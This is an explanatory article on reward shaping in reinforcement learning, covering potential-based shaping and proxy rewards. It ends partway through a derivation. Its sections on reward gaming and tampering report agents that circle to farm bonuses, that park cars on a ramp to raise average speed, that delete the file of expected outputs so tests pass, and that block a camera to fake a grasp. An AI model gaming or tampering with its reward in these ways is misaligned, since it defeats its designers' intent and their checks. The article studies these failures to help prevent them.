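# Reward shaping and its pitfalls: the designer's objective and the agent's own reward

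## Objective reward, internal reward and the reward an agent experiences

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called the reward. Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to that signal so that the agent learns faster. The designer, the person who chooses the rewards, wants a certain result, such as a won game or a robot that walks, and must express it as rewards the agent can learn from.

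The rewards an agent learns from sometimes match what the designer wants exactly, but often they do not, either because the designer made a mistake or because the agent learned better from some other signal. There are then three different quantities to distinguish. The objective reward is the score by which the designer judges the agent's behaviour. The internal reward is the signal the agent learns from. The experienced reward is the total internal reward the agent receives over its lifetime.

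### A line of four states

A small example illustrates most of the vocabulary. It has four states in a line, s1, s2, s3 and s4. A state describes the agent's situation, which here is its position. In each state the agent picks one of two actions. "Right" moves it one state forward, and "left" moves it one state back, except in s1, where it stays put. Each run of the task, called an episode, starts in s1 and ends when the agent enters s4. Entering s4 gives a reward of 1, and all other moves give 0.

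A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Comparing two policies takes a single number for a whole run of rewards, and the usual choice is the return, the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and on this line it is 0.9. An agent that walks straight to s4 collects 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.9² = 0.81. An agent that goes right, then left, then right three times collects its 1 on the fifth move, for a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Without discounting, both returns would be 1, so only discounting makes the longer route worse on this task.

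The value V(s) of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. The values under the optimal policy are easiest to compute backwards from the goal. Moving right from s3 gives a reward of 1, so V(s3) = 1. Moving right from s2 gives no reward and leads to s3, so V(s2) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Similarly, V(s1) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. No reward follows s4, so V(s4) = 0.

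| State | Optimal V | Optimal Q for "right" | Optimal Q for "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| s2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| s3 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |

"Right" beats "left" in every row, which is all the agent needs to know in order to act well.

The agent does not start with this table, of course. Q-learning, an algorithm that Watkins introduced in 1989, builds it from experience. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and landing in state s′, the agent revises one entry:

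Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)]

The bracketed term is a new estimate of the move's value, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action b available in the new state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards this estimate. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks suitably over time, the entries converge to their optimal values.

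### Defining success and steering towards it

Suppose the agent starts with zeros throughout the table, uses α = 1, always takes the action with the higher entry and breaks ties at random. In the first episode every entry ties, so the agent moves at random and takes 12 moves on average to reach s4. That episode changes only one entry, Q(s3, right), which becomes 1. The second episode sets Q(s2, right) to 0.9, and the third sets Q(s1, right) to 0.81. From the fourth episode on, the agent heads straight for s4.

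Twelve moves and three episodes are few, but on a line of 100 states the same agent needs 9,900 moves on average to find the reward for the first time, and 99 episodes before the reward affects its value estimate for the first state.

The reward of 1 at the goal defines success correctly, since the policy with the highest return is the one the designer wants, but it guides an agent poorly early in learning. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, call these two roles evaluation and guidance. They point out that conventional reinforcement learning confounds them by using the objective reward for both.

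A reward that is zero almost everywhere is called sparse, and designers are most tempted to add other rewards when the original is sparse. Wiewiora (2017), in an encyclopedia entry titled *Reward Shaping*, uses chess as an example. The natural reward is for a win or a loss, which comes only at the end of a long game, so the agent can't easily tell which moves led to it. Feedback matters most early in learning, because it determines which promising behaviours the agent tries soon and which it may not try for a very long time. Designers therefore reward signs of progress as well. On the four-state line, the obvious addition is a small bonus for each step to the right.

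The word "shaping" comes from animal training. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 proposed building up complex behaviour by guiding animals through simple acts. Much like a designer who shapes an agent's reward, a trainer gives an animal food for half a trick to steer it towards the full trick, which is the actual goal.

Standard textbook advice, by contrast, is that the reward should express what the designer wants done, and that hints about how to do it belong elsewhere, such as in the agent's starting estimates. This is because an agent rewarded for progress may find a way to keep collecting those rewards without reaching the goal. Whether that happens depends on the size and form of the extra reward.

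### The designer and the agent

If the two jobs are separate, two different reward functions can do them. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) reached this idea by considering evolution in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* In the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, rewards come from a "critic" in the agent's environment. They argue that this picture is seriously misleading for animals, because an animal's reward signals always arise inside it, for example in its dopamine system. They therefore divide the learner's environment into an external part, the world, and an internal part, the rest of the animal's body and brain.

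Fitness lies outside the agent. In the formal version, a fitness function gives one score to an agent's whole history, while a reward function gives the agent a number at each step, and only the reward function enters the Q-learning update. The two don't have to agree mathematically. Evolution selects the reward function, and the animal then spends its life learning which behavior is worthwhile under that function in the place where it was born.

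Internal reward is broader than intrinsic motivation. Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when someone does something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself, and extrinsic when they do it for a specific rewarding outcome. Both intrinsic rewards, such as satisfying curiosity, and extrinsic ones, such as food, reach the learner as internal reward. Learned values are distinct from internal reward because they predict it. They also differ from one environment to the next, whereas the reward function stays fixed for the agent's whole life.

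The 2009 paper is written in terms of fitness throughout. In later work, members of the same group replaced evolution with a human designer. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) define separate reward functions for the designer's goals and the agent's, and ask whether the two should be the same, a question they describe as "seldom asked". They acknowledge that assuming the two are the same is a powerful simplification and that dropping this assumption makes the design process more complex.

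In a companion paper, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg and colleagues add that designers usually give the agent their own reward to align its interests with theirs. But the problem fixes only the objective reward. The designer can choose the agent's reward, and the optimal reward problem, as this group calls it, is to choose the one that yields the most objective reward.

A prior question is whether a reward can define the designer's goal at all. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that it can, because whatever we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories. A reward that depends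 only on the latest step can express those preferences if and only if they obey five axioms.

Four of these conditions are the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. The fifth, which concerns time, requires that adding the same step to the start of two different histories scales the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1 that is specific to that step. The discount factor comes from this condition.

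Some ordinary goals fail the test, such as maximising earnings while keeping expected damage below a limit. A designer with this goal prefers a modest plan within the limit to a lucrative one that exceeds it. But if the designer mixes each plan half and half with a very safe third plan, the lucrative mixture may fall within the limit, and the designer then prefers it. The axiom of independence forbids this reversal, so no single reward of the simple sort captures the goal.

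Bowling and colleagues also distinguish two cases by who holds the goal. With "subjective goals", the agent holds the preferences and could compute the reward from its own observations. With "objective goals", a designer holds the preferences and passes the agent a signal that reflects them. The designer has a separate stream of observations, which may be richer than the agent's. Bowling and colleagues credit the roles of designer and agent to Singh and colleagues.

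Bowling and colleagues' account only partly matches Sorg's framework, which is easy to miss because both use the word "objective". Bowling and colleagues' designer sends the agent a reward that encodes the designer's own preferences, so the same signal both defines success and trains the agent. Sorg's designer can send a different reward. The theorem establishes when a reward can define success, but it doesn't address how well an agent learns from that reward. In the four-state line, for example, the reward defines the goal correctly but leaves an untrained agent choosing actions at random.

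### Three totals from one life

In one environment from the 2009 experiments, the objective, internal and experienced rewards are distinct. The environment is a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. One corner always has food and another always has water. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step, but the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. Drinking relieves its thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 at each step.

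The objective reward (called fitness in the paper) is 1 for every step on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking earns nothing. Singh and colleagues tested thousands of internal reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The function whose agents ate the most gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being only hungry, 1.0 for being only thirsty and 0.5 for being neither. A hungry agent therefore received slightly less reward when it was also thirsty, although thirst is not part of the objective.

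Here is an invented stretch of 1,000 steps in the life of an agent with that internal reward:

| Condition | Steps | Objective reward per step | Internal reward per step | Objective total | Internal total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 500 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 | −25 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 400 | 0 | −0.01 | 0 | −4 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 10 | 10 |
| Neither | 90 | 1 | 0.5 | 90 | 45 |
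| Whole stretch | 1,000 | | | 100 | 26 |

The designer looks at the objective total, which is 100, while the agent's updates use only the numbers in the internal column. If these 1,000 steps were the agent's whole life, its experienced reward would be 26. Some authors treat this figure as a rough stand-in for happiness, though the calculation doesn't imply that the program feels anything. Bratman and colleagues define almost the same two quantities as averages per step, calling them "objective utility" (here 0.1) and "guidance utility" (here 0.026).

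Experienced reward also differs slightly from what the agent maximises. A Q-learning agent is trained to maximise the discounted return from the present onward, whereas the experienced and objective totals both count every step of its life equally. Singh, Lewis and colleagues stress in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the discount factor is part of the agent and is not used to calculate fitness.

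The totals are only loosely related. According to the same article, adding a constant to a reward function does not change which behaviour is optimal. If the designer subtracted 0.1 from all four internal rewards, an agent that behaved just as before would still eat 100 times, but its experienced reward would fall from 26 to −74.

That freedom depends on the task not being divided into episodes. On the four-state line, where rewards stop once the agent reaches the goal, a constant bonus of more than 1/9 per move makes staying on the line forever more rewarding than entering s4.

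## How a designed reward comes to differ from the objective

The constant bonus that keeps an agent on the four-state line forever is one of the simplest design mistakes. A designed reward can differ from the objective in four main ways. The designer may add a bonus that changes which behaviour is best. The reward may be a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the objective, that omits something the designer cares about. The task may be impossible to express as a reward on single states and actions. Or the agent may interfere with the process that produces its reward.

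### Bonuses that pay for going round in circles

Take the obvious addition to the line, a bonus b for each step to the right with no charge for stepping left. An agent that walks straight to s4 collects b, b and 1 + b, for a return of

b + 0.9b + 0.81(1 + b) = 0.81 + 2.71b

An agent that shuttles between s1 and s2 collects b on every other move and never finishes:

b(1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = b / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26b

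With b = 0.5, going straight to the goal returns 2.17 and shuttling returns 2.63. The agent can do better by walking to s3 first and then shuttling between s3 and s2, which returns about 5.74b, or 2.87. Both loops score 0 on the objective reward.

| Bonus b | Straight to s4 | Loop between s1 and s2 | Walk to s3, then loop between s3 and s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 1.62 | 1.58 | 1.72 |
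| 0.5 | 2.17 | 2.63 | 2.87 |

The bonus becomes harmful once an agent in s3 does better by turning back than by finishing. Finishing from s3 gives a reward of 1 + b. Turning back gives rewards that alternate between 0 and b, starting with 0, for a discounted total of 0.9b/0.19, or about 4.74b. This exceeds 1 + b when b is above about 0.27. The loop between s1 and s2 beats walking to the goal only when b is above about 0.32.

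Such a loop is a positive reward cycle, a circuit of states that yields extra reward on every lap. On this line, only discounting makes small bonuses safe, because it shrinks the reward from later laps. If γ is 0.99 instead of 0.9, a bonus of about 0.02 is enough to make looping better than finishing. Klassen (2016) works through a similar example without discounting in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each two-move lap adds 1, and the agent can always raise its total by doing another lap before finishing.

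In the best-known real case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*). Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a Danish account of the balancing half of the work, explains that the bicycle was a computer simulation. For that half, the agent received only a penalty when the bicycle fell over, and the bicycle fell about 500 times on average before the agent learned to keep it up.

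To teach the agent to ride to the goal, the two researchers at first rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent then drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to the passage Klassen quotes from their paper.

Retellings often move the circle from the start to the goal. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of failures of this kind, describes the bicycle as circling the goal. The difference matters because a bicycle that circles the goal at a constant distance never gets closer to it, so it would earn no reward for approaching. A bicycle that circles the start earns reward for the half of each lap in which it approaches the distant goal, then moves away without penalty for the other half. At the reported radius, each lap contains roughly 40 to 100 metres of rewarded approach.

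The soccer case is similar, though the evidence is thinner. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) cite a personal communication from David Andre and Astro Teller, who were training a soccer-playing robot. Because possession matters in soccer, they rewarded the robot for touching the ball. It learned to go to the ball and vibrate against it, touching it as often as it could. The bicycle's bonus was for movement and the robot's was for an event, but both agents could return to where they had been and earn the same bonus again.

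Ng and colleagues traced well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses that are not potential-based. Potential-based bonuses have a form that keeps an agent from gaining extra reward by going round a loop of states.

### Proxies that leave something out

A reward can differ from the designer's objective even without an added bonus. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players are meant to finish the race, but they score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent trained on this score that circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and did not finish the race. The loop resembles the bicycle's, but it arose because the score itself did not reward finishing.

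*Specification Gaming Examples* includes the case of a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner rewarded it for speed and penalised it for setting off its bumper sensors, hoping it would learn not to bump into things. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on the back.

Designers use proxies because the objective is often hard to measure. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a recommender system meant to improve its users' well-being. Its engineers can't easily measure well-being, so they rely on clicks or watch time.

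Almost any practical reward omits something, so it would help to know which omissions are harmless. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, gave a formal definition. Write J_true(π) for the expected return of policy π under the true reward, which is the objective reward here, and J_proxy(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The proxy is hackable if, among the policies under consideration, there are two policies π and π′ with

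J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ would raise the proxy and lower the objective. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares about all three rooms equally, so the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that gives 1 for a clean attic and nothing for the other two rooms is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 while cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom also ignores the kitchen, but it is unhackable as long as the robot simply picks a set of rooms and cleans them, because it never scores one clean room above two, or two above three.

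The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If the agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same expected return.

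The proof rests on the fact that expected return is a weighted sum. Let F_π(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s. Then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F_π(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Each policy can be drawn as a point whose coordinates are these visit counts, and each reward function then has a direction in which return rises fastest. If the proxy and the true reward have different directions, some small step goes up on one and down on the other. An agent that can adjust its action probabilities slightly can take that step. If only finitely many policies are available, there are gaps between the points, and a proxy can then be unhackable without agreeing with the true reward everywhere.

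Under this strict definition, a proxy is hackable if it ranks even two poor policies in the opposite order from the true objective, even if no learner would ever move from one to the other. Nearly every useful proxy is therefore hackable, though many may do no harm in practice. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are conservative, and they leave open when a hackable proxy is approximately safe, or safe under limited optimisation. They conclude that learned reward functions are better treated as aids to training than as specifications to maximise.

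The formal definition of reward hacking is also narrower than ordinary usage in one respect. It requires the objective to fall while the measured reward rises, whereas people often use the term even when the objective merely fails to improve.

### What happens as agents become more capable

Pan and colleagues were among the first to study systematically whether training on a flawed proxy does harm in practice. They built nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments, trained agents on each proxy, and scored the results by the true reward. The environments were road traffic with some self-driving cars; an epidemic, modelled on data from Austin, Texas, in which the agent set the level of social distancing; the Atari game Riverraid; and insulin control for a patient with type 1 diabetes.

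"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" sorts proxy rewards by what is wrong with them. A misweighted proxy includes the right concerns but gives one of them too much or too little weight. A proxy with an "ontological" error uses a different measure for the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A proxy with a scope error measures the right thing in only part of the domain, as when a city monitors only its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

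The main experiment varied the number of parameters in the agent's neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall? | Was the drop sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
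| Traffic | Speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too small a penalty for health costs | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost ignored | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
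| Insulin | Health risk replaces overall cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell suddenly at some network size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. It fell with only one of the four misweighted proxies, compared with three of the four ontological ones, though nine cases are too few to support a general rule.

In the clearest example, cars join a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted a short average commute and used high average speed as a proxy for it. Agents with small neural networks merged their cars, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that the cars on the highway, which were far more numerous, never had to brake. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute, because the people on the ramp were stuck there.

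In the epidemic, the larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one. It kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low, which is what its proxy rewarded. The true reward also counted the political damage from imposing restrictions while the public could see few signs of infection.

Extra capability did not always lower the true reward. On Riverraid, the true reward was the ordinary game score, and one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. Still, some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

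Network size was only one measure of capability. With the other Riverraid proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training eventually did. In the traffic simulation, finer control of the cars' acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed roughly level. More testing for infection tended to lower the true reward slightly in the epidemic simulation.

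The sudden drops are the most difficult finding for designers, because testing a weaker agent may not reveal them. The proxies were also not obviously bad, since in most cases they had a strong positive correlation with the true reward. Pan and colleagues suggested comparing each new agent with a trusted one of moderate ability and flagging unusual behaviour, and they published data for testing such detectors.

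Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, returned to the traffic, epidemic and insulin problems with a new definition of reward hacking. They consider a proxy reasonable at the outset if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that a trusted reference policy visits. Hacking occurs when optimising that proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. They showed that penalising the agent for straying too far from those states and actions can prevent hacking. The method needs a decent policy to start from, and it discourages useful departures from that policy as well as harmful ones.

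### Tasks that no reward on single steps can express

A better score might have fixed the boat race, but some tasks have no correct reward of the usual kind, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of whole trajectories. For each of the three, it proves that some environments contain tasks that no reward of the usual kind can express.

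In one of their examples, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, which can be any of the four. The state is just the agent's position.

Suppose a reward made all four of these policies optimal, including always going north and always going east. North and east would then tie for the highest Q-value at the first square and again at the next. An agent could therefore go north once and east once without losing any reward, although this breaks the rule. Optimal policies all share the same optimal Q-values, so an agent can switch between them from one state to the next and still act optimally. A reward that depends only on position and action can't prevent this, because neither records which way the agent went before.

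The designer can repair this by including the direction of the agent's first move in the state, and then rewarding the agent for repeating that direction. The failure therefore comes from the combination of the reward and the state description. A goal such as maximising earnings under a limit on expected damage fails instead because the designer's preferences themselves violate the axiom of independence.

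Abel and colleagues checked whether such tasks are rare. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many kinds of small environment, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings some of the sets could not be expressed, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies may not resemble the tasks people care about, so a designer can't use these results to estimate how often a real task can't be expressed.

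The same paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm, based on linear programming, for finite environments that the designer knows fully. The algorithm either returns a reward that conveys the task or reports that none exists.

One test used a small grid with a goal worth +1 and a fire worth −1, where the agent slipped sideways with probability 0.35. The acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. Q-learning quickly found one of these policies with the reward the algorithm had designed. With the ordinary reward, it settled on slightly different behaviour, because other policies were optimal under that reward.

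### Interference with the reward signal

Even a perfectly chosen reward has to reach the agent, usually through a computer program that receives data about the world and returns a number. A user may update that program from time to time. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses "intended reward" and "observed reward" for roughly what this report calls the objective reward and the internal reward. Reward tampering occurs when the agent inappropriately influences the process that connects the two.

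An agent can tamper with the reward function itself, for example by altering its code or distorting the feedback that trains it. It can also tamper with the function's input, so that a correct function computes a reward from false information. Everitt and colleagues distinguish both from gaming a reward. The CoastRunners boat gamed its score rather than tampering with it, because it hit real targets and the game counted them correctly. An agent that rewrote the score in the computer's memory would be tampering.

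Everitt and colleagues use a running example of a grid where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds. At each step, its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The grid holds more rocks than diamonds, so an agent that could change the program to count rocks as positive could collect more reward by pushing rocks into the goal area, even though nothing is wrong with the original formula. Everitt and colleagues call tampering an instrumental goal, a means of obtaining reward, when the agent can tamper and doing so raises its observed reward.

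Some examples of agents manipulating their own reward are hypothetical, but others have a basis in fact. In 1954 Olds and Milner reported experiments on rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre. The rats pressed the button that activated it so persistently that they forgot to eat and sleep. Some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could in principle use this bug to set its own score.

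*Specification Gaming Examples* includes two cases from machine learning. GenProg, an evolutionary program for repairing software, was scored by comparing a program's output with the correct output stored in a file. It found a solution that deleted the file and had the program output nothing. In another experiment, people judged from a camera image whether a robot hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to hold it. This second case borders on ordinary gaming, because the agent did nothing to the camera.

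Everitt and colleagues judged in 2021 that most agents could not yet seriously tamper with their rewards, and they expected the problem to become more common as agents improved. In one remedy they analyse, the agent evaluates its plans by its current reward function. The agent then has no incentive to rewrite the function just to get higher rewards from the new version.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

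*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a different response to misspecified rewards, in which the agent treats the written reward as evidence about the objective and interprets it in light of the environment the designer wrote it for. The reason is that a designer usually writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it leads to good behaviour there, but the agent may later meet situations the designer never considered.

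The agent starts with a range of possible objectives and a prior probability for each. It assumes that the designer tends to write rewards that work well in the training environment:

P(written reward | true objective) ∝ exp(β × true return of the resulting behaviour)

The true return here is the return that behaviour trained on the written reward earns under the candidate objective. The number β measures how reliably the designer chooses a good reward. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate objective.

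"Inverse Reward Design" uses the example of a robot that crosses terrain. The designer writes a reward with grass and dirt paths in mind, and the robot later encounters lava. No lava appeared in training, so the robot would have behaved the same way there whatever value the reward gave lava. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about lava, even if it lists lava's value as 0, and the robot's beliefs about lava stay at the prior.

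The agent's behaviour then depends on how it plans. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each step gives a reward of −1. A short route takes 4 steps and crosses two squares of lava, and a detour takes 8 steps and avoids them. The agent considers it equally likely that a lava square is worth −10, 0 or +10. Lava is worth 0 on average, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes the short route, with an expected return of −4. If lava is worth −10, that route returns −24. An agent that plans for the worst plausible objective takes the detour, which always returns −8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this kind of risk-averse planning, and in their simulations it helped agents avoid harms that the designer had not foreseen.

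The same caution can also make the agent miss reward. If lava had been worth +10, the short route would have returned 16, and the cautious agent would still have gone round. An agent that avoids everything its designer didn't anticipate may be of little use in a new environment, where much will be unfamiliar but most of it will be harmless. The agent must also recognise lava as new. If its sensors register lava as a dirt path, the written reward appears to cover it, and the agent has no reason to be cautious. The probabilities are also hard to calculate, because they depend on how every other reward the designer might have written would have performed, and the method has to approximate this.

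A more serious limitation is the assumption that the written reward produces good behaviour in training, which the bicycle's reward did not. On the four-state line, a bonus of 0.5 produces an agent that shuttles back and forth and never reaches s4. If the agent assumes that the designer chose this bonus because it led to good behaviour, it will conclude that the designer likes shuttling, unless it has a strong prior in favour of reaching s4 or β is low.

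The method also assumes that one true reward applies in both the old environment and the new one. Abel and colleagues proved that this assumption can fail, because some tasks can be expressed by a reward in each environment separately but not by any single reward in both.

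## Potential-based shaping and why it leaves the best behaviour unchanged

The bicycle agent profited from circling because it lost nothing when it moved away from its goal. An obvious repair is to take the reward back on the return trip, and potential-based shaping does this systematically. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), the state's potential, usually as an estimate of how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives a shaping reward on top of the objective reward:

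F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Klassen repairs his own undiscounted example in this way. He gives the four states on the way to the goal potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, instead of adding 3 for every move in the right direction. Each move itself gives −1, so a step forward still gives −1 + 3 = 2, but a step back now gives −1 − 3 = −4. A lap of two moves therefore gives −2, the same as before he added anything.

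### The theorem and its predecessor

The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell concerns Markov decision processes. Such a process has a finite set of states, a set of actions, a table T of the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state, a discount factor γ and a reward function R. The next state depends only on the current state and action. Let F be any function that gives a number for each combination of state, action and next state. F is potential-based if there is some Φ for which F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) in every case. The theorem then has two halves:

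- Sufficiency: if F is potential-based, every policy that is optimal for R + F is also optimal for R, and vice versa, whatever T and R are.
- Necessity: if F is not potential-based, there are some T and R for which no policy that is optimal for R + F is optimal for R.

*Robusta* (2021), a paper on automatic feature selection, restates both halves of the theorem with their conditions. Without discounting, the theorem also requires an absorbing state, one that the agent never leaves and that yields no further reward, and every policy must eventually reach it. The potential must stay fixed throughout, a restriction that Bahrpeyma (2026) also places on the classical guarantee in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Potentials that change and states that end an episode need extra care.

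The sufficiency half is older than reward shaping in machine learning. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result from 1975, which he called the transformation method. In *Bounds and Transformations for Discounted Finite Markov Decision Chains*, he looked for ways to turn a decision problem into an equivalent one that is easier to solve. The probabilities and rewards in his problems were already known, so nothing had to be learned by trial and error. According to the course notes, he also described changes to the transition probabilities that preserve the optimal policy. Ng and colleagues proved the sufficiency result again and added the necessity half.

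### Why the bonuses cancel

Suppose the agent passes through states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. With the usual discounting, its shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + γ[γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + γ²[γΦ(x₃) − Φ(x₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(x₁) and the next contributes −γΦ(x₁), so the two cancel. The terms in Φ(x₂) cancel in the same way, and so does every later pair. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After n moves, all that remains is

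γⁿΦ(xₙ) − Φ(x₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero as n grows, and the total tends to −Φ(x₀). The policy doesn't affect the starting state x₀, so every policy collects the same total shaping reward, and whichever policy was best before shaping is still best.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) traces the word "potential" to physics, where the energy needed to climb a hill against gravity depends on the starting and ending heights, not on the path between them.

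On the four-state line, a natural potential is minus the number of steps to the goal. That makes Φ equal to −3 in s1, −2 in s2, −1 in s3 and 0 in s4. With γ = 0.9, the six possible moves earn these shaping rewards:

| Move | Calculation | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| s1 to s2 | 0.9 × (−2) + 3 | 1.2 |
| s2 to s3 | 0.9 × (−1) + 2 | 1.1 |
| s3 to s4 | 0.9 × 0 + 1 | 1 |
| s3 back to s2 | 0.9 × (−2) + 1 | −0.8 |
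| s2 back to s1 | 0.9 × (−3) + 2 | −0.7 |
| "Left" in s1, staying put | 0.9 × (−3) + 3 | 0.3 |

An agent that walks straight to s4 collects 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 1 = 3 in shaping reward, which is −Φ(s1). An agent that shuttles forever between s1 and s2 alternately collects 1.2 and −0.7, for a total of (1.2 − 0.63)/(1 − 0.81), which is also 3. An agent that chooses "left" in s1 forever gets 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3 as well. Only the first agent also earns the objective reward, so its return is 3.81 and the others' is 3. This difference of 0.81 is the same as it was without shaping. With the one-sided bonus of 0.5, by contrast, shuttling had a return of 2.63 and walking straight to the goal had a return of 2.17.

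In the table, a lap from s1 to s2 and back earns 1.2 − 0.63 = 0.57, and staying put in s1 earns something at every step. Repeating the lap only brings the agent closer to a total of 3 that it would also have received on the way to the goal, even though the lap looks like a positive reward cycle. Without discounting, the shaping rewards around any loop sum to zero.

### Q minus Φ, for every policy

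The cancellation works from any starting state and after any first action. Write Q and V for the values of a policy under the objective reward, and Q′ and V′ for its values once the designer has added shaping. For every policy, good or bad,

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

Φ(s) depends on the state but not on the action, so subtracting it shifts every value in a row of the Q-table by the same amount. In s2, the optimal values were 0.9 for "right" and 0.729 for "left". With Φ(s2) = −2, they become 2.9 and 2.729, and "right" is still higher by 0.171.

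Klassen reaches the same identity for optimal policies through the Bellman equation, which ties each optimal Q-value to those of the next state:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max_b Q(s′, b)]

Here E is the average over possible next states. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and subtract it again inside the maximum:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_b (Q(s′, b) − Φ(s′))]

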